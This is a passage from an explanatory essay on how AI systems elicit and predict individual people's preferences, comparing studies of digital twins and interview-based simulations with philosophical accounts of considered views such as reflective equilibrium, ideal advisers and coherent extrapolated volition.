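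The researchers also claim that GATE brings up considerations people hadn't anticipated. Their evidence is participants' ratings, from 1 to 7, of how far the chatbot raised issues they had not considered. The ratings were higher for bread and email than for news. They show that the questions felt new to people, but not that the new considerations changed anyone's verdict. The participants who wrote paragraphs provide better evidence that people overlook things. After they saw the test cases, their ratings of how well they had covered their preferences fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for news and from 5.4 to 4.8 for bread.

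A chatbot that raises new considerations might also change what people think. The researchers compared people who had talked to the chatbot with people who had written paragraphs, and found no sign of this in the share of "yes" answers to each test case. But changes in opposite directions would cancel out in that comparison. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking with language models temporarily shifts people's value priorities.

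Asking a model for an informative question doesn't guarantee one. When the researchers used Mixtral, an open model, one participant mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction and then got more than ten questions about it. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, the model next asked how running might build resilience in "real-world emergency preparedness". An explicit estimate of information gain should have ended this line of questioning much earlier, since another question on the same theme would have added little information.

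### Reflection first, then a personal reward function

If people construct preferences as they answer, it may help to give them time to do so before recording anything. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system on this idea called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment. It works in two stages:

1. The person names a value, such as respectfulness, and sees several examples of an AI agent's behaviour. The system picks them by sorting a large pool into clusters and taking the most typical example from each. The person comments on every example. A language model then guesses which features she is using and suggests others she could consider, and she explains which of them matter to her. If this changes her mind, she goes back and revises her comments.
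2. The model predicts her verdicts on new examples, finds the one it is least sure about, and asks for her verdict and an explanation. In the full design it repeats this until it is confident enough.

The resulting reward function is a language model rather than a set of weights. It reads the entire conversation and classifies each new example as respectful or not.

Picking the example with the least certain verdict uses only the first half of the formula for information gain, so the system may select a case that Ana would decide at random, like the question about thrash and death metal. Asking her to explain partly helps, because "I really can't decide between these" is informative when a bare verdict would not be.

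Blair and colleagues tested the system, running on GPT-3.5, with 30 people from the University of Waterloo. In the first study, 21 of them taught it what counts as respectful behaviour for an agent gathering apples among its neighbours' orchards. In the second, nine taught it how a self-driving car should act when every option may harm someone. To save time, each person went through each stage at most once. Everyone then labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers used 20 for testing and 30 to train ordinary neural networks.

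| Method | Respectful farming | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and explanations, no reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on the person's own 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The farming column shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on each of the two verdicts, so guessing scores 50%. Training on everyone's labels did no better than guessing because people meant different things by "respect". One participant looked only at whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others each used seven features. People agreed more about driving, where eight of the nine considered both the number of casualties and the traffic rules.

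The version with reflective dialogue did better than the version without it by 9 points in the first study and 12 in the second, though the second study had only nine people and its estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27. It is less clear that reflection caused the improvement. Only seven people in the first study and one in the second entered the loop for revising their views, and the dialogue also gave the model more text to work with. People also labelled the scenarios after the dialogue, and several told interviewers that the system's suggestions had made them reconsider what respect means. If those suggestions influenced the labels, a model that had read them would have an advantage in predicting those labels.

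The authors describe their method as sample-efficient because it needed four to six examples, while the networks needed 30. But the dialogue took longer. Labelling 50 driving dilemmas took just under 12 minutes on average, so 30 would take about seven, while the dialogue took more than 18. Labelling also led to more accurate predictions for driving. For farming, the dialogue took about twice as long as 30 labels but predicted better. Participants already knew the material when they started labelling, which probably made it quicker. A newer model than GPT-3.5 might also learn more from the same conversations.

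### When the answer depends on the situation

A preference Ana states about one situation may not hold in another. She might ignore drinking when allocating kidneys but consider it when allocating livers. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee et al., 2025) tested whether language models keep preferences from different situations separate. In its example, a researcher wants a paper to emphasise classical methods when working with Dr. Chen and computational methods when working with Dr. Park.

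Their benchmark has 756 histories, each with eight earlier conversations and a new request. The request mentions the situation but not the preference, which the model has to infer. In a third of the histories, the user has an opposite preference in another situation. In another third, the user used to have the opposite preference in the same situation. Language models played the users, and human annotators checked that the conversations expressed the relevant preferences.

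About half of what the best of ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, inferred matched the user's preference (49.1% precision), and it found about two-thirds of what that preference contained (64.6% recall). When it saw only the conversations about the same situation, precision rose to 69.6% and recall to 84.5%, so much of the difficulty was in picking out the relevant conversations. Kim and colleagues examined 50 of the worst answers from another model, DeepSeek-R1, and found that 86% drew on the wrong situation. Most models did better when a preference had changed over time than when a user held two opposite preferences at once, apparently because they relied on the latest conversations.

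These models are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The simulated users were also unusually cooperative. They named the situation at the start and kept giving feedback until the assistant fully satisfied them, whereas a real person might accept a mediocre answer without revealing what she wanted.

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) gives some idea of what ordinary conversation reveals. Twenty people texted a chatbot for a month, averaging about 159 exchanges each, and a language model then predicted their answers to a 57-item questionnaire about values. The predictions matched people's own answers moderately well, but overestimated how much they valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Participants objected when the AI read too much into things they had happened to mention. By the end, 13 of the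 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values, which measures the system's persuasiveness rather than its accuracy. The questionnaire measures values that are meant to hold across situations, so the study did not test whether a model could follow a real person's preferences from one situation to the next.

### Stated reasons and choices as evidence

The main objection to learning preferences from conversation is that people's accounts of their reasons may not match what drives their choices. Wu's participants explained choices they had never made. One participant in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Park and colleagues' two-hour interviews improved predictions of survey answers but not of choices in games played for real money. However, the simulations played more rationally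 than people do, with or without an interview to draw on, so the result for games doesn't show that people described themselves wrongly.

How much the objection matters depends on how often people's accounts are wrong. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to Ana subtracting 0.3 points for each daily drink, as she did in the first section, and to her ignoring drinking. It could show her two patients who are identical except that one had five drinks a day. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, she picks the other patient 82% of the time if she counts drinking and 50% if she ignores it, so her choice provides an expected 0.08 bits of information. The model could instead ask whether she would hold drinking against a patient. If her reply has a 90% chance of correctly describing how she chooses, the question provides an expected 0.53 bits, more than six times as much. The two methods are about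 equally informative when that chance is 67%, and below that the choice is more informative.

This comparison assumes that Ana's errors are random. If she mistakenly believes that she ignores drinking, she will give the same wrong reply every time, and asking again won't help. But with enough pairs to choose between, her choices would show that she favours lighter drinkers.

People can also explain things in conversation that their choices rarely show. Most of Blair and colleagues' participants combined features using conditions and priorities, which a weighted sum can't fully express. Ana can say in one sentence that children come first unless the other patient has waited twice as long, but 60 random pairs might not include enough cases to reveal the exception. Her reasons can also suggest how she would treat features that aren't in any of her pairs. If she disregards drinking because she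 considers alcoholism an illness, she would probably disregard drug addiction too.

People can also admit that they don't know. One of Blair and colleagues' participants reported deciding several difficult driving dilemmas by "vibes". A forced choice would look like any other verdict in the data, but a model given this explanation can give the choice less weight. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) also allows for people having no preference. It first predicts whether a person has a preference at all, which separates indifference from a weak preference, and then predicts which option she favours. Both predictions draw on her earlier verdicts, her explanations and records of how she used the interface.

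Converting what people say into numbers introduces further errors. Some systems use a language model to estimate, from what a person said, quantities such as how much she would pay for various items. The difference between her estimated prices for two items should equal the estimated payment that would make her indifferent to swapping one for the other. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested for this kind of consistency and concluded that no single scoring function can faithfully summarise such estimates. A model could therefore misjudge a person's trade-offs even if everything she said about herself were true.

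An AI can use both kinds of evidence by treating a stated reason as a hypothesis and testing it on choices. In *PREDICT*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues do something similar with preferences that a language model infers from behaviour. They break each preference into components and check it against several examples of what the person did. If Ana says drinking doesn't matter, the model can show her a few pairs that differ mainly in drinking. If she keeps choosing the lighter drinker, her stated rule is a poor guide to her next choice, although she might still want an AI to follow it when acting for her.

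## How accurately one person's answers can be predicted

Park and colleagues used their two-hour interviews to test how well a language model could answer questions on a person's behalf. Their main test was the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey covering politics, religion, family, work and confidence in institutions. All 1,052 participants took it after the interview and again two weeks later. For each of 150 questions, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 some information about a participant and had it choose an answer. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the answer the participant gave the first time.

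| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| A short paragraph the person wrote about herself | 59.7% |
| Demographics (age, gender, race, ideology and party) | 60.4% |
| Her answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Her interview | 69.4% |
| Her interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, using a model trained on other participants | 75.2% |
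| Her own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

With only demographics, the model was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Adding the interview raised accuracy by nine points, and so did adding people's answers to other survey questions. Interviews helped more with questions about background, work and religion, while survey answers helped more with questions about attitudes, so using both worked better than using either alone.

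The 75.2% came from Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model. The researchers trained it on other participants' interviews, survey answers and responses to the same 150 questions, then tested it on people it had not seen. Before this training, it scored 69.0% from the same information. When they trained it with demographics alone, it scored only 62.2%, so the training did little without detailed information about each person. The method also needs hundreds of other people to have answered the same question. Researchers could collect those answers for Ana's kidney pairs, but not for a case nobody has thought of yet.

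Removing a random 80% of each interview transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, which kept about three-quarters of the interview's gain over demographics. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary gave 68.7%, so the model was relying mostly on what people said and little on how they said it. A 24-minute interview still might not work as well as a two-hour one, because it would have to skip topics, whereas a random cut leaves fragments from every part of the conversation.

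The overall score also includes both questions about facts and behaviour, such as whether the person has a job, and questions about social and moral attitudes. In the transcripts, people stated or implied the answers to 70% of the questions about facts and behaviour, but only 24% of those about attitudes, and they stated just 1% of the attitude answers outright. Ana's views on kidney patients are attitudes of this kind. On questions whose answers people neither stated nor implied, the model given the interview still scored about five points higher than the model given demographics.

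### Dividing by retest agreement

Researchers often report normalised accuracy, which is a model's accuracy divided by people's retest agreement. For the interview and survey answers together, normalised accuracy is 72.8/79.5, or 92%. The well-known 85% figure from an earlier, 2024 version of Park and colleagues' study is also a normalised accuracy.

A ratio of 92% overstates how well the model captures the individual, because the measure gives so much credit for predicting what most people say. Predicting the most common answer scores 75% (59.3/79.5) without using any information about the person, and predicting from demographics scores 76%.

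A stricter measure starts from the commonest answer and asks how far the model closes the gap to retest agreement:

share of gap closed = (model − commonest answer) / (retest − commonest answer)

With the interview and survey answers, the model closes (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), or 67%, of the gap. The interview alone closes 50%, the specially trained model 79%, and demographics 5%. These figures describe personal prediction better because they count only what the model gains by knowing about the individual. They still depend on the baseline, which requires the sample's own answers to find the most common ones. When Park and colleagues instead took the most common answers from the public 2022 survey, those matched 56.3% of the sample's answers on the 132 questions available for comparison.

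### Why retest agreement is not a strict ceiling

Both measures treat 79.5% as a perfect score but, as the first section explained, a model that always predicts a person's usual answer can beat her retest agreement. On yes-or-no questions, Ana's retest agreement would be 79.5% if she gave her usual answer 88.4% of the time, independently on each occasion:

0.884² + 0.116² = 0.795

If 88.4% were the true limit for the General Social Survey, the interview and survey answers would close only 46% of the gap between 59.3% and that limit, since (72.8 − 59.3) / (88.4 − 59.3) ≈ 0.46.

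The limit could also be as low as 79.5%. Ana might answer 59% of the questions the same way every time and toss a coin on the other 41%. Her retest agreement would again be 79.5% (0.59 + 0.41 × 0.5), but no model could beat that score on average, since nothing predicts a coin toss. For yes-or-no questions with independent answers, retest agreement of 79.5% is compatible with any limit between these two figures. Many of the survey's questions have more than two options, which changes the exact range but still leaves the limit uncertain. People may also remember their answers from two weeks earlier. If Ana remembers and repeats an answer that wasn't her usual one, her retest agreement rises, but her usual answer is no easier to predict.

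The simulations were more consistent than the people they imitated. Park and colleagues ran them twice for 200 participants, using both the interview and the survey answers. The two runs gave the same answer 95% of the time, while the participants repeated their own answers 80% of the time. In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) argues that a clone of a person should match the whole distribution of answers she might give. By this standard, if Ana says yes to a question 88.4% of the time, her clone should too. But if the clone's answers varied independently of hers, they would match only 79.5% of the time, whereas a clone that always said yes would match 88.4% of the time. A clone can therefore score higher on ordinary accuracy by being more consistent than the person. An assistant that chooses for Ana would do well to ignore her slips, but a researcher simulating a realistic survey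 needs to reproduce them.

### New studies with the same people

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They started from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions about their demographics, personality, cognitive abilities, economic preferences and susceptibility to common reasoning errors. They write that twins built from this dataset had predicted hidden answers with 72% accuracy in their first test, or 88% of retest agreement, but that the test had not compared them with simulations based only on demographics.

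Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes towards hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. Each person's twin was GPT-4.1 with that person's earlier answers in the prompt (about 128,000 characters in total), and it answered the same new questions.

They measured accuracy by how close the twin came to the person:

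accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the two answers) / (range of the scale)

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. A separate correlation for each outcome measures whether the people who gave higher answers had twins who also gave higher answers.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
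| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The difference in accuracy between the last two rows is small enough to be chance. The full twins scored 0.119 higher than random answers, but a model that knew nothing about the person scored 0.105 higher, which is 88% of the same gain. The measure also gives cautious guesses high scores. If people's answers were spread evenly along a scale, a program that always chose the midpoint would score 0.75.

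Personal information improved the correlation more than it improved accuracy, and Peng and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. With demographics alone, their twins' answers might both be 3. With full information, the answers might be 3 and 5. Each answer is still one point off, so accuracy hasn't changed, but the answers are now in the right order. Still, an average correlation of 0.20 is weak, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence.

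Peng and colleagues tested whether the language model or the data limited the predictions by training XGBoost, a standard statistical method, on other participants' answers to each new question. Even with data from 650 people, its average correlation stayed below 0.29, so the 500 earlier answers apparently contained limited information about the new outcomes, whatever the method. The twins, which were given no one's answers to the new questions, matched the correlation of an XGBoost model trained on about 180 people and the accuracy of one trained on about 75.

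### Why the two teams got different results

The most important difference is probably in the questions. Park and colleagues removed near-duplicate questions, but a person's view on one kind of public spending can still help predict her view on another. Their two hours of conversation with each participant also touched on many of the survey's subjects. Peng and colleagues gave participants new experiments, often on topics their earlier answers didn't cover.

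Park and colleagues' results vary with the question in the same way. Participants played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to give to a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions of their choices were off by an average of 0.27 when it used demographics and 0.29 when it used the interview and survey answers, which was not a statistically significant difference. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and using each person's own earlier choices gave 0.21. No transcript stated how someone would play, and Claude Opus 5.5 found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. The two-hour interviews about people's lives didn't improve the predictions because they contained almost nothing relevant to the games.

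Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, had several models predict people's answers to a personality questionnaire. The models did nearly as well with a selection of the most relevant information about each person as with everything available. This is further evidence that the relevance of the information matters more than the amount, and it suggests that a few questions about fairness and punishment might help predict Ana's choices between patients more than a long account of her childhood would.

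The teams also calculated correlation differently. Park and colleagues correlated each person's five trait scores with the five predicted scores, then averaged over people. Their headline figure for personality was 0.86, compared with 0.95 when people retook the test themselves. If most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, a model can do well on this measure by predicting the same typical profile for everyone. Predictions from demographics alone scored 0.73, although they were no closer to people's real scores than the sample average was. Peng and colleagues instead took one outcome at a time and correlated predicted and actual values across people, so a model that gives everyone the same answer gets no credit.

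Park and colleagues report both kinds for predictions based on interviews:

| | Across one person's answers | Across people | Retest, across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Economic games | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

The change of measure explains much of the contrast, but not all. Park and colleagues also estimated a correlation of 0.57 across people for survey questions with ordered answers, well above Peng and colleagues' 0.20. But for the games, Park and colleagues' correlation was 0.11, which is lower than Peng and colleagues' average.

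The studies also used models from different generations, which seems to matter less. Park and colleagues had earlier run their simulations with GPT-4o. Moving to Claude Opus 5.5 raised accuracy on the General Social Survey from 56.2% to 60.4% when the model was given demographics and from 65.6% to 69.4% when it was given interviews, so the advantage of interviews stayed at about nine points. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best overall results from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down, which raised the average correlation to 0.23.

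Zhang and Ma's tests with other models on Twin-2K-500 support this. The six models' average accuracy across 17 tasks on reasoning and decisions ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. Correlations for individual questions were mostly below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were indistinguishable from chance. Correlations across each person's answers were again much higher.

Peng and colleagues published their data, but Park and colleagues have withheld their interviews to protect participants' privacy, so outsiders can't check Park's results as fully. Park and two other authors co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, after they had designed the study and collected the data. The team registered its main analyses in advance, but not the ones that used survey answers or further training.

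### Individuation

A twin can be fairly accurate and still miss what is distinctive about a person. Individuation is how much a prediction reflects a particular person rather than a typical member of her group. To measure it, researchers ask the same model the same questions without telling it anything about her, then compare the twin's answers with these generic answers and with her own.

Peng and colleagues' twins failed this test. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answers were on average 0.252 away from the person's, 0.175 away from the generic model's, and 0.132 away from those of a twin built from the person's demographics. Peng and colleagues call this last pattern stereotyping, because even with 500 answers about the person, the twin's answers were closest to what demographics alone would suggest.

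Park and colleagues found the same weakness in twins built from demographics, which matched the generic answers 75% of the time and the person's own answers 61% of the time. Twins built with the interview and survey answers matched the generic answers 64% of the time and the person's own answers 73% of the time. They also agreed with the person more often than with a prediction from her demographics, but by only 3.6 percentage points.

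The test somewhat underrates twins when people answer inconsistently. If Ana clicks on the wrong patient, a twin that correctly predicts her usual choice will be further from her recorded answer, but no further from the generic model. Peng and colleagues also found less variation among twins than among people on 154 of the 164 outcomes, but slips can make people's answers more varied, so even a perfect model of everyone's usual answers would show some shortfall. Inconsistency can't explain why the full twins were barely more accurate than those given only demographics, though, since both were compared with the same human answers.

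When twins capture little of what distinguishes one person from another, their answers to different questions also correlate too strongly. In Park and colleagues' sample, the average strength of the correlation between two survey answers was 0.12 among people, compared with 0.36 among twins built from demographics and 0.21 among those built from interviews and survey answers. Random inconsistency in people's answers weakens these correlations, but correcting for the amount found in the retest would raise 0.12 only to about 0.16. The twins' answers also followed political ideology more closely than people's did. If Ana is a liberal who favours long prison sentences, her twin is therefore too likely to give the typical liberal answer on sentencing.

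Models are particularly likely to mispredict people with extreme traits. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models people's social-media posts and had them answer a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person would. Access to the posts did not consistently improve the predictions, which often stayed near the middle of the scale for people with very high or very low scores. When given a person's actual trait scores, GPT-4 could turn them into suitable answers, particularly for extraversion and neuroticism, so its main difficulty was inferring personality from posts. These results are worse than those from interviews, perhaps partly because the models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are now old and people rarely write posts to describe their personality.

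Another distortion that Peng and colleagues describe is representation bias, which means that twins are more accurate for some groups than others. In their study, twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Park and colleagues compared seven groups from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. When they used demographics, accuracy differed by 7.9 percentage points between the best and worst predicted groups. With the interview and survey answers, the gap shrank to 5.2 points. People's own retest agreement also differed by 5.2 points between groups, so the remaining gap may exist partly because some groups answer less consistently.

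Ideological bias means that twins' answers lean in one direction. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' answers showed more trust in other people and more acceptance of algorithms in hiring than the real participants' answers did. Park and colleagues found almost no lean towards the left or right, but a test for left-right bias would miss a bias in favour of technology.

### Hyper-rationality

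Hyper-rationality is a twin's tendency to give better-informed or more logical answers than the person would. Peng and colleagues' twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly where people made mistakes. The twins also did not show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior version of an option makes people more likely to choose the original.

Zhang and Ma give two clear examples. In one task, people estimate the number of African countries after seeing an arbitrary number, which usually pulls their estimates towards it. Three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, at least 93% of the time. In another scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine because they would rather risk harm from doing nothing than from acting. For five models, between 0.2% and 9.4% of the twins refused, depending on the model.

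Some models reproduce more human errors than others. In Zhang and Ma's tests, DeepSeek V4-Flash showed 11 of 16 effects found in the human sample, while five other models showed between five and seven. But a twin can also reproduce a bias because its model's training data described the experiment. Peng and colleagues' twins strongly tended to stick with the default option in a well-known experiment, but not in a new one. A twin's success in a famous experiment is therefore poor evidence that it would share a person's biases in other situations.

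In the economic games, twins built from participants' interviews and survey answers were hyper-rational, keeping more money for themselves than the participants did. Park and colleagues' participants sent 68% of their money to the other player in a trust game and contributed 74% to a shared fund in another game, while their twins sent 52% and contributed 56%. The specially trained model gave away too much, 90% in both games. It had the lowest average error, but it did so by making nearly the same choice for everyone.

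If Ana's choice between two kidney patients depends on which feature is at the top of the screen, a hyper-rational twin may fail to predict when her choice changes, because it weighs the features the same way each time. That makes it a worse model of her current view. Its consistency doesn't make its answer her considered view, because that consistency comes from the language model rather than from her reflection.

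### Predicting a person from what people in general prefer

A model can predict many of a person's choices without any information about her if it can predict what most people prefer. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested this with life stories, each several paragraphs long, about someone's work, family, income and death. They created many versions by varying details such as income and age at death, then had about 2,900 Americans choose which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4 also chose a life from each of the same pairs. It could not have learned the survey's results in training, because the researchers had not yet published them.

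Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person more often, 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first. People who saw the same pair again about four weeks later made the same choice 74% of the time.

This doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 understands people better than they understand one another. Another person's choice is a poor predictor partly because it includes her own slips and unusual tastes, whereas the model mostly gives the popular answer, and gives it consistently. Abdel Haq and colleagues separated these causes by assuming that people sometimes choose according to their real preference and otherwise pick at random. If q is the probability of a random pick, a person's two answers to the same pair are related only when neither is random:

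retest correlation = (1 − q)²

The observed correlation of 0.489 gives a q of about 0.30. With this randomness removed, an estimated 80% of people, on average, prefer the same story in a pair. GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in about 86% of pairs when answering immediately and 92% when reasoning, though the uncertainty is large enough that the true figure could be 100%.

GPT-5.4 predicted people's choices more reliably than their trade-offs. Abdel Haq and colleagues calculated how much income people would give up for a longer life or to avoid hardship at work. GPT-5.4's immediate answers implied amounts within 50% of the human ones. Its reasoned answers predicted choices better, but implied amounts that were off by 50% to 150%. A model can therefore predict choices well and still misjudge how much weight people give each consideration.

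The estimates also imply that information about the individual could raise an AI's accuracy by up to 14 percentage points, if the assumption about random picks is roughly right. A model that always predicted the majority's preference would match 71% of people's actual choices, because it would match 80% of the non-random choices and half of the random ones (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3). A model that always predicted each person's real preference would match 85% (0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3), well above the retest agreement of 74%.

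GPT-5.4 captured almost none of this potential gain. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave it each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added the person's answers to eight questions about subjects such as risk, work and longevity. Neither the demographic details alone nor the combination meaningfully improved the results. Eight short answers provide far less information than an interview, but these dealt directly with the trade-offs in the stories, so it is surprising that they helped so little.

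## What makes a view considered

The tests so far concerned people's current views. Before trying to predict what Ana would think after a year of reflection, we need to know what would make that view considered. "Considered" can refer to at least four qualities, and a view can have any one of them without the others.

A view is better informed if the person holds it with fewer false beliefs or more relevant true ones. Suppose Ana marks obese patients down because she assumes that a new kidney would do them less good. The screen shows that A and B would each gain ten years, so her assumption is wrong for this pair. Once she notices, the weight term drops out of her scores from the first section, and A's score minus B's rises from −0.3 to +0.1. The Bradley-Terry formula now gives a 52% chance that she picks A, so the prediction changes from B to A. Ana still cares about the same things and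 has only corrected a belief about how much a new kidney would help.

A view is more consistent if it fits better with the person's other views. Ana's circular choices from the first section would become a ranking if she reversed any one of them, but each reversal would rank a different patient first. Consistency requires her to give up at least one choice but doesn't determine which. It also permits terrible views, since someone who always gave the kidney to the patient whose name came first alphabetically would never contradict herself.

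A person endorses a view by her own standards if she is still content to hold it once she sees why she holds it. Ana might realise that violent crime troubles her mainly because a man with a record once attacked her brother. If she believes that people who have served their sentences deserve the same treatment as anyone else, she will reject that reaction. Someone with other standards might trust the reaction more because it came from experience.

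Thinking for a long time doesn't guarantee any of this. Ana could spend a year brooding on the attack, read nothing, talk to nobody, and end up more certain but no better informed. She could also correct her mistake about weight in ten seconds. Experiments on deliberation measure how much people's views change when they get information and time to discuss it, but someone still has to decide which changes are improvements.

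### Considered judgments and reflective equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls used "considered judgments" to mean judgments that people make in conditions that favour good judgment. He excluded those they make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from one of the answers. Ana's first choice of B would qualify if she was calm and confident, because she gains nothing either way. So a person's judgment can be considered in Rawls's sense after a few seconds' thought without being their considered view.

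For Rawls, these judgments are the starting point for reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's judgments about cases and her general principles fit together. To reach it, she goes back and forth between the two and revises whichever she is less sure of. Ana might begin with her judgment that B should get the kidney and explain it with a principle: the more people depend on a patient, the stronger the patient's claim. This implies that a factory owner with 200 employees has a stronger claim than a mother of three, which Ana rejects, so she revises the principle to count only children. The revised principle puts a patient who couldn't have children at a disadvantage, which bothers her too. If this bothers her more than passing over B's children does, she gives up both the principle and her original judgment.

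In the more demanding version, which philosophers call wide reflective equilibrium, Ana also considers rival principles and the arguments for them. Both versions aim at consistency and at views she endorses, but neither specifies how to weigh principles against verdicts. She could keep a simple principle and accept some verdicts that feel wrong, or keep her verdicts and accept a messy principle. In physics, researchers can learn how much to trust simple theories by checking their predictions. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, asks why anyone should apply the same standard of simplicity to ethics if ethics has no independent answer to check against.

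### Ideal advisers

A different tradition, the full-information account, holds that what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts, including what living through each option would be like. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces this tradition to John Stuart Mill, who held that the way to compare two options is to ask someone fully acquainted with both.

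The simplest version has an awkward consequence, which *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* illustrates with a trip to the cinema. Looking up the film times is good for someone who wants to see a film, but a fully informed version of her already knows the times and has no wish to look them up. Many philosophers therefore ask what the informed version would advise the actual person to do or want. Richard Brandt, Peter Railton, David Lewis and Michael Smith published four influential accounts between 1979 and 1994:

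| Philosopher | How the person changes | What then counts |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt | She confronts the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy | The desires that survive |
| Railton | She has full, vivid information and makes no errors of reasoning | What she would want her actual self to want |
| Lewis | She imagines the option as fully as possible | What she would desire to desire |
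| Smith | She has all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and deliberates correctly | What she would want her actual self to do |

Brandt's account has no separate adviser. The four philosophers also weren't all answering the same question. Railton was defining what is good for a person, while Smith was defining what a person has reason to do. Either approach could extend to Ana's verdict on two strangers.

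Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, point out a difference that matters more for prediction. Some theorists require the informed person to keep her fundamental values, while others let those values change. In their example of a simple correction, Ahmed prefers to leave home at 6:00 because he wrongly believes he would otherwise miss the 7:00 train. If he could leave at 6:30 and still catch it, both kinds of theory would correct him. They could disagree about Ana, because both would correct her mistake about weight, but she could come to favor drawing lots only under a theory that lets her values change.

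### Extrapolated volition and the long reflection

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) adapted the idea as a goal for a very powerful AI. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him what he asked for would not help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what she would want if she "knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the person she wishes she were. "Coherent" means that the AI would combine the volitions of all humanity and act where they agree.

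Arbital's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, lists three directions for extrapolating one person's volition: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge, with some added self-control. Ana's mistake about weight calls for more knowledge, and her reaction to violent crime calls for more self-knowledge and self-control.

Yudkowsky also proposed three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation:

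- Spread is how unpredictable the result is. If Ana would draw lots in seven out of ten possible versions of her year and choose B in three, her volition has considerable spread.
- Muddle is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to her. She would accept a short-distance extrapolation as soon as someone explained it, whereas one at long distance would be incomprehensible to her.

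The philosophers Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), discuss a version for humanity as a whole. In their "long reflection", people would first make the world safe from catastrophe, then take as long as they needed to work out what kind of future is worth having before committing to one. People would do the reflecting themselves instead of having an AI predict the result, as Yudkowsky proposed. This avoids prediction errors, but it would take too long to help an assistant that has to answer for Ana this afternoon.

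### Why follow a considered view?

The case for acting on people's considered views rather than their current ones rests on four claims. Applied to Ana, they are:

1. Her present answers contain errors that she would admit.
2. There is a fact about what she would think under stated conditions.
3. That outcome does not depend on arbitrary details of the conditions.
4. It has authority over her now.

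If all four are true, an AI acting for Ana should follow the answer she would reach rather than the one she gives. They also depend on one another. For example, if there is no fact about what she would think, then what she would think can't have authority.

### Errors a person would admit

Fred and Ahmed are the easiest cases for the first claim, because each has a goal and a false belief about how to reach it, and each would thank whoever corrected him. Carlsmith lists eight typical reasons for looking past what people currently want, and thinks only one is straightforwardly of this kind. In another, a woman is passionate about a cause but would reject her feelings if she knew they came from a wish to impress a friend. In a third, a man is about to buy a grand piano, although he knows the money could save several lives. He would donate it if he imagined those lives more vividly. He has no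 false belief to correct, and whether he is making a mistake depends on whether he judges better when he imagines the lives vividly. Inferring which choices are errors is difficult even with complete records of what someone does.

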